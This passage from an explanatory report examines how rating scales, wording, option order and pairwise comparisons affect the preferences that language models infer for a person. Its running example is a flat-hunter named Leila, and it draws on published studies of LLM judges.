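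### Harmless and harmful changes

The table lists some things that could happen to Leila's ratings.

| Change | Canal | Mill | Tower | Mill's place between tower (0) and canal (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0 to 100) | 90 | 70 | 20 | 0.71 |
| New scale from −5 to +5 | 4 | 2 | −3 | 0.71 |
| Every score moves halfway towards 50 | 70 | 60 | 35 | 0.71 |
| Whole numbers from 1 to 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
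| No score above 75 or below 25 | 75 | 70 | 25 | 0.90 |
| Canal and mill change places | 70 | 75 | 20 | 1.10 |

The first three rows express the same preferences because they differ only by a positive affine rescaling, which changes the zero and the unit. Going from 0–100 to −5–+5 is one such rescaling, and squeezing every score evenly towards the middle, as in the third row, is another. Squeezing does harm only when the scores are compared with or added to numbers that weren't squeezed. A website that shows only flats scoring above 65 would now hide the mill flat, and adding Leila's scores to a flatmate's unsqueezed ones would give her wishes half their proper weight.

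The last three rows change the preferences themselves. Rounding to three steps puts the mill flat exactly halfway up the scale. Cutting off the ends of the scale puts it close to the canal flat, as if Leila hardly cared which of the two she got. Reversing the order produces wrong results even in a procedure that uses only rankings.

When utilities are fitted to partly random choices, their unit depends on how consistent the choices are, as with Bradley-Terry scores. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) removes this ambiguity by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. The last column of the table rescales ratings in the same way, so it shows the harmful changes but not the harmless ones.

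### Scoring the same texts on sixteen scales

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested how much language models' scores change with the rating scale by having five models score the same texts on sixteen scales. The models rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from US news, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The results apply to preference elicitation only by analogy, because the models scored texts rather than anyone's preferences between options.

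The sixteen scales came from three design choices. A scale allowed either whole numbers or decimals, had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and either was centred on zero or had no negative numbers. Jo and colleagues compared only the 40 pairs of scales that differed in exactly one of these respects, such as whole numbers from −5 to +5 and whole numbers from 0 to 10.

To compare two scales, they first converted each score *r* on a scale running from *a* to *b* to a common range:

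*z* = (*r* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

A 4 on the scale from −5 to +5 and a 9 on the scale from 0 to 10 both become 0.9. Numerical sensitivity is the average distance between the two normalised scores of the same text. For *N* texts and scales *s* and *t*,

SS_MAE = (1/*N*) Σ |*z*_*i*,*s* − *z*_*i*,*t*|.

Semantic sensitivity measures whether the verdict changes. It divides the range into a low, a middle and a high third and counts the texts that end up in a different third:

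SS_switch = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*g*(*z*_*i*,*s*) ≠ *g*(*z*_*i*,*t*)],

where *g* gives the third, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two thirds differ and 0 if they match.

| Design choice that changed | Average shift in score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the scale's length and changed the category of roughly one text in five.

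Unavoidable rounding explains some of this effect. If texts were spread evenly along the scale, perfect rounding to the nearest of three points would shift scores by 0.125 on average and recategorise one text in six. Jo and colleagues measured a slightly larger shift, 0.146, between decimals and whole numbers on three-point scales. On 21-point scales, perfect rounding would shift scores by only about 0.013 and recategorise fewer than 2 per cent of texts. They measured a shift of 0.078, and at least 18 per cent of texts changed category at every scale length, so rounding explains little of the effect on fine scales. Random variation between calls explains another part. The three open models ran at temperature 1, so their scores would have differed somewhat even between two calls on the same scale, and neither formula subtracts this variation.

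Explaining the criteria more fully did not help. Half of the prompts included a detailed rubric that divided toxicity into parts, such as insults and threats, and had the model score each part before giving a final score. This changed sensitivity to each design choice by at most 0.007. Since clearer criteria didn't reduce the instability, it seems to arise when the model turns a judgement into a number. More reasoning helped slightly. For the three open models, the average shift was 0.006 to 0.016 smaller at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest, depending on the design choice. But for one of them, Qwen3.8 27B, the share of texts that changed category with the number of points on the scale rose from 19.1 to 22.0 per cent.

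The scoring task mattered far more. Between 8 and 10 per cent of film reviews changed category, compared with 13 to 15 per cent of news sentences and 29 to 40 per cent of comments scored for toxicity.

### From texts to preferences

A similar test of preference elicitation would give a model one person's description and a set of options, and change only the scale. No published study seems to have done this. LILO, a 2025 system that learns a person's utility from a language model's feedback, comes close, because its developers tried both pairwise choices and scores from 0 to 1. But Ford and colleagues point out that this comparison changed the statistical model and the options in the queries as well as the response scale.

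Preferences may show a similar instability, because in both cases a model has to read a text, form a judgement and express it as a number. The failure of rubrics suggests that the last step is the weak one. Of the three tasks, scoring film reviews is the closest to scoring Leila's message, since a reviewer also describes likes and dislikes in ordinary words. Film reviews were the least affected, which is encouraging. However, a reviewer has judged the film that the model is scoring, whereas Leila has never seen the mill flat. The model has to infer her opinion of it, and that judgement may be less firm.

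The two formulas also don't show how much a shift would distort a set of preferences. Suppose a new scale moves Leila's normalised scores from 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, which leaves her preferences intact. If the scores instead become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, her two best flats are now tied. In both cases the average shift is 0.10 and no flat changes category. A study of preferences should rescale each person's scores so that the worst option is 0 and the best is 1, and then compare the order and the gaps.

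Jo and colleagues give some indirect evidence that order is more stable than scores. For film reviews, the rank correlation between the models' scores and human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.95 across all models, prompts and scales, and was lowest on the three-point scales with whole numbers. If the same is true of preferences, options as far apart as Leila's 90 and 70 would probably keep their order on a different scale. A gap of 5 points is only half the typical shift, so a developer should treat it as a tie unless scores on a second scale show the same order.

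### Where zero lies

Toxicity scores moved so much mainly because of negative numbers. On scales with decimals and no negative numbers, the models put 12 to 22 per cent of comments in the top third. On scales centred on zero, they put 47 to 52 per cent there. Jo and colleagues think the models took 0 to mean "not toxic", although the prompt gave that meaning to the lowest number. A mildly rude comment might then score 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 but +1 on a scale from −5 to +5, which normalise to 0.2 and 0.6. Unlike political leaning and sentiment, toxicity has no natural opposite for the negative numbers to represent.

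People react to negative numbers in the same way. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey that asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. The scale ran from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", but half of the cards numbered it from 0 to 10 and the other half from −5 to +5. On the first version, 34 per cent of people chose a number from 0 to 5, while only 13 per cent chose the equivalent numbers, −5 to 0, on the second. With both versions converted to 0–10, the average was 6.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second.

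Schwarz and colleagues found the same effect when students rated how successful their parents had been, so a dislike of giving oneself a negative score is a less likely explanation. Rating someone else is also closer to what a proxy does. In another experiment, 22 students read another person's rating of his satisfaction with his health and guessed how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. A score of 1 on the 0–10 scale suggested 1.0 visits on average, and the equivalent −4 on the −5 to +5 scale suggested 2.2. The numbers had changed the meaning of the bottom label from an absence of satisfaction to dissatisfaction. Schwarz et al. (1994), in *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, also found the effect in opinions of politicians, which are closer to preferences. Every politician got better ratings on the −5 to +5 scale, both by post and by telephone.

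A model that responds to negative numbers on a scale is therefore treating an ambiguous question as people do. Preference prompts are often ambiguous in this way. The scale for "How much would Leila like the tower flat?" could run from no enthusiasm to great enthusiasm, or from strong dislike to strong liking. A 2 out of 10 fits the first reading, while a −3 implies that she would be unhappy there, which her message doesn't establish. Both research teams advise using negative numbers only when the bottom of the scale stands for a real opposite. For preferences, it would also help to define zero, for example as "no better than having no flat at all".

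### Avoiding the ends of the scale

A model may also underuse the highest and lowest scores, a bias called central tendency. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested for it with a medical screening task in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The models received 597 such drawings, about a hundred for each score, and a written scoring guide.

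GPT-5 came within one point of the official score 92 per cent of the time, as often as an image model trained specially for the task. But its errors were concentrated at the ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings officially scored 0, it gave 57 a 1. Of the 100 officially scored 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet also gave scores too close to the middle.

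When a drawing deserves a 0 or a 5, a wrong score can only be too close to the middle, so these errors alone are weak evidence of compression. The comparison with the specially trained model is better evidence, though the difference is moderate: 34.0 per cent of GPT-5's scores were wrong in the direction of the middle, against 25.6 per cent of the trained model's. At the top of the scale, GPT-5 may also have had trouble ranking the drawings. It gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to 22 that deserved a 5, which suggests that it could barely tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can give top scores but withholds them. The evidence for compression is clearer at the bottom, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to only two that deserved a 1.

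Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each score, reduced the problem. The share of 5s it scored correctly rose from 22 to 52 per cent, but the share of 0s rose only from 35 to 41 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also removed the medical language from the prompt, in case the model was being cautious about anything resembling a diagnosis. This made the scoring worse, with only 5 per cent of the 5s scored correctly.

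If models treat preferences as they treat clocks, they would compress the scores unevenly, which is the harmful kind of compression. For example, options that should score 5, 4 and 0 would get 4, 4 and 1, which ties a person's favourite with the runner-up and makes an unacceptable option look merely poor. Errors like these can change which agreement a bargaining solution selects. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 would restore the ends of the scale, but it cannot separate two options with the same score. Asking the model to compare the top options directly might separate them.

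### Rasch measurement

Scores can also depend on the rater, because some raters are stricter than others. Rasch measurement separates the rater's strictness from the thing being rated. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which rated online comments for hatefulness. The models answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. Most questions had five possible responses.

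The Rasch model describes the choice between two neighbouring responses, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

ln(P_*k* / P_*k*−1) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*_*k*.

Here *θ* is how hateful the comment is, *δ* is how much hatefulness the question requires, *α* is the rater's severity and *τ*_*k* is the threshold for moving up to response *k*. If *θ* is 2, *δ* and *α* are 0.5 each and the threshold is 1, the right-hand side is 0, so the rater is equally likely to choose either response. For a stricter rater with an *α* of 1.6, the right-hand side is −1.1, so the rater is three times as likely to stay at "agree" as to move up.

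The thresholds should rise from one response to the next. For a middle response to be the most likely one, a comment must be above the threshold into that response and below the threshold out of it. If the second threshold is lower than the first, no comment can meet both conditions, so that response is never the most likely one. A five-step scale then effectively has fewer steps.

Sachdeva and Boudol built one scale from nine models' ratings of 5,990 comments and compared it with a scale built from human ratings. The two scales ranked the comments very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but their distances were less alike. The questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale, so the models needed stronger evidence before giving high ratings on them. The models' thresholds followed no general order on these three questions, but were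 in order on four milder ones.

Agreement between raters, the usual check for reliability, would have missed the disordered thresholds, because raters can agree closely while all skipping the same steps of a scale. On the violence question, the models' agreement with each other was 0.758, where 1 is perfect, even though the thresholds were out of order. People also had trouble with the three disordered questions. The published human scale merges the five responses to each into two because the original responses had not worked well, and the correlation of 0.916 uses the merged responses. The disorder is therefore partly due to the questions, and it doesn't show that models use rating scales worse than people do.

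A rater's severity matters most when different models score for different people. All nine models rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human did, but some were stricter than others. If one model scores rooms for both Ana and Ben, its strictness affects both of them. But if Ana's proxy runs on a generous model and Ben's on a strict one, a procedure that adds up their scores will favour Ana for reasons unrelated to either person. Replacing a model with a newer one could have a similar effect, since among 33 models the more capable ones tended to be stricter.

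### Money, time and round numbers

An amount of money has an advantage over a score out of 100, because a dollar means the same thing in every prompt. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use this to give a Bayesian learner its starting estimate. The weights in a utility function have no natural unit, so instead of asking a language model for a weight they ask, for instance, how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the answer is *V* and a franc is worth *c* units of utility, the weight of each minute of travel is

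*β* = −*c* × *V* / 60.

If the model answers 30 francs for an hour, a minute is worth half a franc. If the options have no price, the model rates each feature from −100 to 100 against a baseline. On seven sets of real people's choices, these starting estimates predicted 5 to 40 percentage points better than an uninformed one. The model's answers therefore contain useful information, but the result doesn't show whether a different unit would have produced the same weights.

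A familiar unit also doesn't make an answer consistent, as Ford and colleagues found when they compared dollar amounts from different types of question.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test of units in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*. They gave three models the hotel-room choices described earlier, first with prices in Hong Kong dollars, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, and then with the same prices converted to US dollars. The values inferred from the models' choices were broadly similar, with some exceptions. GPT-4o's choices implied a more extreme value for access to the hotel's club when prices were in US dollars, and in one run Llama 3.3 70B's choices implied a preference for lower floors.

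This result is reassuring about choices but is weaker evidence about stated amounts, because converting two prices at the same rate leaves their ratio unchanged, and a model can pick a room without producing a number. The prompts in this test also did not describe the guest.

Rounding can also distort stated amounts. Suppose a model would give monthly rents of $1,200, $1,100 and $800 for Leila's flats, but the prompt asks for weekly rents. The exact equivalents are $277, $254 and $185. If the model rounds to the nearest $50, its answers are $300, $250 and $200. The mill flat drops from 75 to 50 per cent of the way up the scale, and the gap between the two best flats grows from $100 to the equivalent of $217 a month.

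Round numbers can also distort choices. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models, all since superseded, whether a user should accept money for some inconvenience. Some models suddenly became more likely to refuse when the offer reached exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, although a higher payment should never make an offer less attractive. This was notable in DeepSeek V3 when the user had to wait for an appointment. The equivalent sum in another currency would usually not be a round number, so changing the currency could change the answer.

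Models can also make mistakes when they compare quantities in different units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that the small model Qwen3-4B-Base made more mistakes the closer the quantities were, and that its accuracy depended on whether the prompt said "cm" or "centimeter". A related model with reasoning often wrote out the conversion correctly. Even so, it is safer for a program to convert all prices to one unit before a model compares a flat at $280 a week with one at $1,200 a month.

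No published study since 2025 appears to have asked a model for the same person's valuation both per month and per year, or both in money and in time. Comparing monthly and yearly valuations would be an unusually clear test because a yearly rent is exactly twelve times a monthly one, so any other ratio between the averaged answers would be an error. With two rating scales, a difference could instead come from what their labels suggest.

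### Planted numbers

An anchor is a number in the question that pulls the answer towards it when it should have no influence. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured this effect in GPT-2, a model from 2019. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the model's average estimate by 4.9 points in one version of the question and by 12.5 in another, or 9 and 23 per cent of the distance between the anchors. More recent models also showed the effect in the simulated price negotiations of *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), where a high opening offer from the seller led model buyers to accept worse deals.

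According to the review of earlier research in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), models resist anchors when they are confident and remain susceptible when they are not, whether or not they are right. This could distort estimates of willingness to pay. Leila mentions no amounts, so a model has little reason to be confident about the highest rent she would pay, and an asking price in the prompt could easily become the anchor. Leaving the asking price out of the question, as Ford and colleagues do, removes the most obvious anchor.

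The size of this effect in preference elicitation is unknown, because no study seems to have added an irrelevant number to a prompt describing a person and measured how that person's valuations change. A simple test would compare two versions of Leila's message, one saying that she now lives at 650 Station Road and the other at 1450 Station Road. The highest rent she would pay for the canal flat should be the same in both.

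## Rewording, option order, and scores versus comparisons

A model's answers can also change when a developer repeats a question, rewords it or lists the options in a different order. Averaging removes the random part of this variation but not the systematic part.

Suppose a model scores the mill flat for Leila, the nurse with early shifts. Its scores average 74 when the question is how much she would enjoy living there and 66 when the question is how well the flat would suit her. With either wording, individual scores have a standard deviation of 6.

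| Calls | Expected average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with "enjoy" | 74 | 6.0 |
| 9 with "enjoy" | 74 | 2.0 |
| 100 with "enjoy" | 74 | 0.6 |
| 100 with "suit" | 66 | 0.6 |
| 50 with each | 70 | 0.6 |

A hundred calls give a very precise estimate of the answer to one wording, but they don't shrink the 8-point gap between the wordings. If "enjoy" added 8 points to every flat's score, the flats would still compare the same way, but the comparison is distorted if the word raises some scores more than others, for instance by drawing attention to the study and away from the ride.

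The order of the options can have a similar effect. Say the model picks the canal flat over the mill flat in 90 per cent of calls when the canal flat comes first, and in 50 per cent when it comes second. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model, these shares are 2.20 and 0. If the canal flat's real lead is *d* and coming first adds *b* to a flat's score, then *d* + *b* = 2.20 and *d* − *b* = 0, so both are 1.10. Coming first therefore matters as much as the real difference between the flats, but a developer who always lists the canal flat first couldn't separate the two effects.

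### Repeated calls

Most measurements of these effects come from research on "LLM judges", language models that grade texts, often other models' answers. A judge that picks the better of two answers does much the same job as a proxy that picks the better of two flats, but the criteria differ, so the results apply to personal preferences only by analogy.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models judge the same texts three times with identical prompts and settings. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha,

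α = 1 − *D*_o / *D*_e,

where *D*_o is the observed disagreement and *D*_e is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. The correction for chance matters. If a judge gives the same verdict to 95 per cent of texts, two unrelated runs would agree 90.5 per cent of the time by luck, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent gives an alpha slightly below zero.

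When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they judged which of two chatbot conversations was better, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, and Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3 per cent of the time. Newer models may well be steadier, since GPT-5.4 repeated its choice between life stories more than 90 per cent of the time, although that was a different task.

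Taking the majority verdict of the three runs raised accuracy against human labels on the summaries from 69.8 to 72.3 per cent for DeepSeek and from 79.4 to 80.6 per cent for Qwen. Switching off random sampling, so that the model always gives the same answer, requires only one run but gave 69.3 and 79.2 per cent. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe this as a loss of performance, though the difference from an average single run is no larger than the usual variation between runs. Switching off sampling also prevents the developer from seeing how uncertain the answer is.

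Scores benefit from averaging too. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. The reliability of a single score, meaning the share of the variance that comes from real differences between solutions, was *r* = 0.748. Averaging *k* runs divides the variance of the noise by *k*, which raises the reliability to

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = (5 × 0.748) / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 0.937.

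This matches the value measured for the five-run average. A judge that overrated the same solutions in every run would also get 0.937.

### Swapped options

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) clearly sets out the tests that researchers now use for order effects. The swap test reverses the order of two options and checks whether the model still picks the same one. The transitivity test draws sets of, for example, five options and counts how many contain no preference cycle. On pairs of summaries, GPT-3.5 kept its choice after a swap 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice.

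A model's choices can be free of cycles and still change when the options are swapped. Mistral 7B's choices had no cycles in 95.1 per cent of the sets, but it kept its choice after a swap only 59.9 per cent of the time. For example, if a model always picked the first option and the program always listed options alphabetically, its choices would form a perfectly transitive ranking in alphabetical order.

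Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran the swap test on thirteen models. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and asked each model to judge all 15 pairs in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability, while in the hard set they all came from one model and were close in quality.

| Judge | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts, easy set | Hard set |
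|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The students' figures aren't quite comparable, because different students judged the two orders, so they include disagreement between people. The models' verdicts can also change by chance as well as because of the order. With the shares in Leila's example, 90 and 50 per cent, one call in each order would give conflicting choices half the time. If order had no effect and the model picked the canal flat 75 per cent of the time in both orders, the choices would still conflict 37.5 per cent of the time.

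Feng and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 verdicts on each question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, the average was 4.08. A quarter of the 15 pairs had inconsistent verdicts, and each of those pairs needs at least one change, which accounts for at least 3.75 of the 4.08. Contradictions among three or more options therefore add very little.

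The direction of a model's inconsistencies can help separate order effects from noise, because random noise should favour the first and second positions equally. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found that when GPT-5.4-mini compared school texts for how easy they were to understand, 97 per cent of its inconsistent pairs favoured the text that came first. When it compared student essays, only 3 per cent did. Because the bias reversed between tasks, a developer can't measure it once and apply the same correction to every task.

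Brocai and Becker argue that these inconsistencies usually affect rankings less than their number suggests. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-likelihoods of the two possible verdicts on a pair differ by exactly the gap in strength between the options, so a wrong verdict on a close pair is almost as likely as the right one and barely changes the fitted ranking. Most inconsistencies did involve close pairs. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict for 66 per cent of the closest quarter of pairs and 96 per cent of the most distant quarter. The small model Gemma 3 4B gave inconsistent verdicts on 78 per cent of pairs, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with teachers' judgements. GPT-5.4-nano was inconsistent on only 22 per cent, but its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

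This is reassuring for a ranking of many flats that uses many comparisons in both orders, but less so if Leila has narrowed her search to two flats that suit her almost equally well. A single comparison in one order could then determine where she lives.

### Reworded questions

There is less evidence about rewording. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase their comparison prompt ten times. The models' agreement with human judgements varied between paraphrases, and was generally higher for those where the models also did better on the swap test.

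They also tried a stricter kind of rewording, asking which option was worse instead of which was better. With two options and no ties, the answer to one question determines the answer to the other. On the summaries, Llama 3 8B gave compatible answers only 48.9 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would, while DeepSeek's V2 chat model did so 84.9 per cent of the time. Both models are now very old, but the test is easy to repeat. A developer could ask which flat Leila would like less and check that the model doesn't name the one it said she would like more.

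Feng and colleagues tried several prompts with the small model Qwen3-4B and found little change in its overall rate of inconsistency. This supports their use of the rate to compare models. It doesn't show that individual answers stay the same when the prompt is reworded, because a model could contradict itself on a third of pairs under each of two prompts and still pick different winners.

### Are comparisons better than scores?

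Developers often hear that language models are poor at giving scores but good at making comparisons, and some systems, such as the mediation service Mediator.ai, rely on comparisons. There are good reasons to expect comparisons to work better. They don't need a rating scale, so the result doesn't depend on where zero lies or how many points the scale has. Each option also gives the model context for judging the other, which it lacks when it scores an option alone. Finally, a coarse scale can give two options the same score even when they differ.

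Scores and comparisons often disagree. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had Llama 3.1 70B score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The comparison didn't match the scores in 23.3 per cent of pairs, and they blame the coarse scale for much of the mismatch. They cut the figure to 14.9 per cent with a method that mainly involves asking for a finer score and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. A 60 per cent chance of 4 and a 40 per cent chance of 5, for example, becomes 4.4. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 77.7 per cent of pairs in the easy set and only 41.5 per cent in the hard set, and no other model did better on either. Feng and colleagues suspect that the scores are at fault, but you can't tell from a disagreement which answer is wrong.

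Only a comparison with known preferences can settle that. Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2025) made one in *LILO*, which describes a system for finding good designs, such as a car body that is both light and safe. In each round, the system tries several designs, a decision maker comments on the results in ordinary language, and a language model turns the comments into preferences between designs. A statistical model then fits a utility to these preferences and proposes new designs. The language model compares pairs of designs in one version of the system and gives each design a utility between 0 and 1 in another. Averaged over ten test problems, the pairwise version was better at identifying the best design so far and found better designs.

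Ford and colleagues pointed out that this result is confounded, since the two versions also differed in their statistical models and, after the first round, in the designs they judged. The versions also collected different amounts of data, with up to 64 comparisons per round in the pairwise version and one score per design in the other. A cleaner test would keep the designs fixed, turn the scores into pairwise preferences and fit the same statistical model to both. In addition, Llama 3.3 70B simulated the decision makers, given a description of the true utility.

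*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used rankings by real people. It tested two ways of picking one item from a list too long for a person to read. Both start from a paragraph in which the person describes what matters to them.

LISTEN-U builds a utility formula. The language model reads the paragraph and gives a weight to each numerical feature, such as price or flight time. A program scores every item with these weights and picks the one with the highest score. The model then reads a full description of this item, criticises the choice and revises the weights, and the process repeats.

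LISTEN-T runs a tournament in which the model chooses between items and never scores them. The program draws a random batch of items, and the model picks the one the person would like best. After several batches, the winners meet in a final round.

One expert in each field wrote the paragraph and ranked some of the items by hand. Jovine and colleagues checked how highly the expert had ranked each method's choice. To measure how well a simple weighted formula could fit the expert's taste, they also generated 1,000 formulas with random weights and counted how many put the expert's favourite first. The last column shows which method did better when both ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

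| Task | Items | Random formulas that found the favourite | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam timetable | 4,938 | 0.1% | LISTEN-U |
| Student's flight from Chicago to New York | 903 | 0.3% | LISTEN-T |
| Student's flight from New York to Chicago | 800 | 0.5% | LISTEN-T |
| Headphones | 77 | 23.2% | LISTEN-U |
| Professor's flight from Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 32.6% | LISTEN-U |

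LISTEN-T was the safer method, beating random selection and an unweighted average of the features on every task. LISTEN-U won more often, but on the students' flights it did little or no better than the unweighted average. Part of the explanation is that the instructions for the Chicago flight set firm limits that a weighted sum can't express, such as a maximum price of $400 and no departure before 12:30 on the Friday. Jovine and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a strict budget and required features to the request for headphones. LISTEN-U's choices became much worse, while LISTEN-T's stayed about as good.

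LISTEN-U did best on the exam timetable, even though almost no random formula found the expert's favourite. But Llama did about equally well without the expert's paragraph, presumably because anyone can tell that a timetable should have few clashes. The result is therefore weak evidence that models can turn a person's words into preferences. On headphones, where tastes differ more, removing the paragraph made the choices much worse.

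LISTEN is often relevant to the choice between scores and comparisons, but it doesn't test scores that a language model assigns directly. In LISTEN-U, the model gives weights and a program calculates the scores. LISTEN-U's failures show the limits of a weighted sum, and a model that scored each flight directly might have respected the price limit.

Other studies find that comparisons are easier to bias than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer a model had judged worse of two and rewrote it to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. This reversed the preference in about 35 per cent of cases when the model compared the answers, but in only 9 per cent when it scored each one separately from 1 to 7. The four judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

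Scores in the same study reflected real differences in quality, although two answers of equal quality got identical scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Ties this frequent could make scores look stable even if they were insensitive to quality, because a method that nearly always gives the same number will rarely reverse a preference. But Tripathi and colleagues also compared correct answers with answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions. Both methods could identify the better answer when the style was unchanged. When the worse answer was assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate as before.

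The earlier study *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) also found that comparisons strengthen a judge's bias toward long and authoritative answers. Having the model analyse each answer separately before comparing them reduced this bias, and on a standard set of questions it worked better than scoring the answers separately. So a comparison can keep its advantages if the model first considers each option by itself.

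For Leila, the equivalent of an assertive answer is a listing that an estate agent has written very confidently. If the tower flat's listing is written this way and the mill flat's is plain, a direct comparison may exaggerate the tower flat's appeal. A program can prevent this by reducing every listing to the same kinds of facts.

A related weakness of tournaments is that a model's choice between two options can depend on the other options in the batch. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rank answers A, B and C, then A, B and D. Its preference between A and B reversed in 7.1 per cent of cases when C or D came last, and 13.5 per cent when C or D came first.

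Comparisons are therefore not always better than scores. They avoid the problems of rating scales, and they may well be better at ordering options that a coarse scale would tie. Scores are better at showing when two options are about equally good, and style affects them less. If a comparison gives the same result every time, it also doesn't show how strong the preference is.

### Which remedy fixes which fault

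Repeating a call reduces only the random variation. Several wordings also reduce the systematic shifts, provided that these shifts differ from one wording to the next. Suppose the shifts have a standard deviation of *τ* around zero and single answers have a standard deviation of *σ*. If a developer spreads *N* calls evenly over *J* wordings, the typical error is

√(*τ*²/*J* + *σ*²/*N*).

With *τ* = 4, *σ* = 6 and 20 calls, the error is 4.2 points for one wording, 2.2 for five and 1.6 for twenty. Asking twenty wordings once each therefore gives a smaller error than asking one wording twenty times. However, averaging doesn't remove a shift that all the wordings share. If every wording leaves the meaning of zero unclear, the meaning of the average will be unclear too.

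Showing each pair in both orders cancels the advantage of a position if the developer averages the log odds. In Leila's example, the log odds of 2.20 and 0 average to the correct gap of 1.10. Averaging the shares of 90 and 50 per cent instead gives 70 per cent, or log odds of 0.85, which makes the preference look weaker than it is.

With only one call in each order, a common rule is to record a tie if the choices conflict. On the same figures, the canal flat would win 45 per cent of the time and the mill flat 5 per cent, with a tie the other 50 per cent. Wang, Song and colleagues get more information from the same two calls by adding up the model's probability for each verdict across both orders and choosing the verdict with the highest total. For Llama 3.1 70B, their methods cut the share of answer sets with contradictory comparisons from 15.2 to 4.4 per cent.

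Allowing ties stops a program from recording a preference where there is none, but adding a "no preference" option is not enough. The judges in the study by Tripathi and colleagues had a tie option and chose it for only 2 to 7 per cent of pairs of equal quality. A better method is to treat a pair as tied when the choice changes with the order of the options, or when the scores differ by less than a set tolerance.

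Two options can each tie with a third without tying with each other, though. If three flats deserve scores of 70, 67 and 64 and the tolerance is 5, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first beats the third. Wang, Song and colleagues count this pattern as a contradiction. Brocai and Becker consider it reasonable, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Their view seems right for preferences, so a program should not treat the flats at the ends of a chain of ties as equally good.

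A model may also be inconsistent because it applies different criteria to different pairs. Feng and colleagues had models write down their criteria once per question and use them for every pair. This reduced the rate of inconsistent pairs by 16.1 per cent and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking by 11.0 per cent. Jo and colleagues found no such benefit from rubrics for numerical scores.

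Using several models helped less. In the hard set, a panel of three strong models was inconsistent on 24.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 25.0 per cent for its best member alone. Letting copies of one model debate often increased inconsistency, and raised Qwen3-4B's rate from 38.6 to 65.1 per cent.

If the model misreads Leila's message and ranks the balcony above the study in its fixed list of criteria, the mistake will affect every comparison, and neither repeating the comparisons nor swapping the order of the options will expose it. But Leila can read a short list and correct it herself, which is much easier than checking dozens of comparisons.

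## Whether one utility function fits the answers

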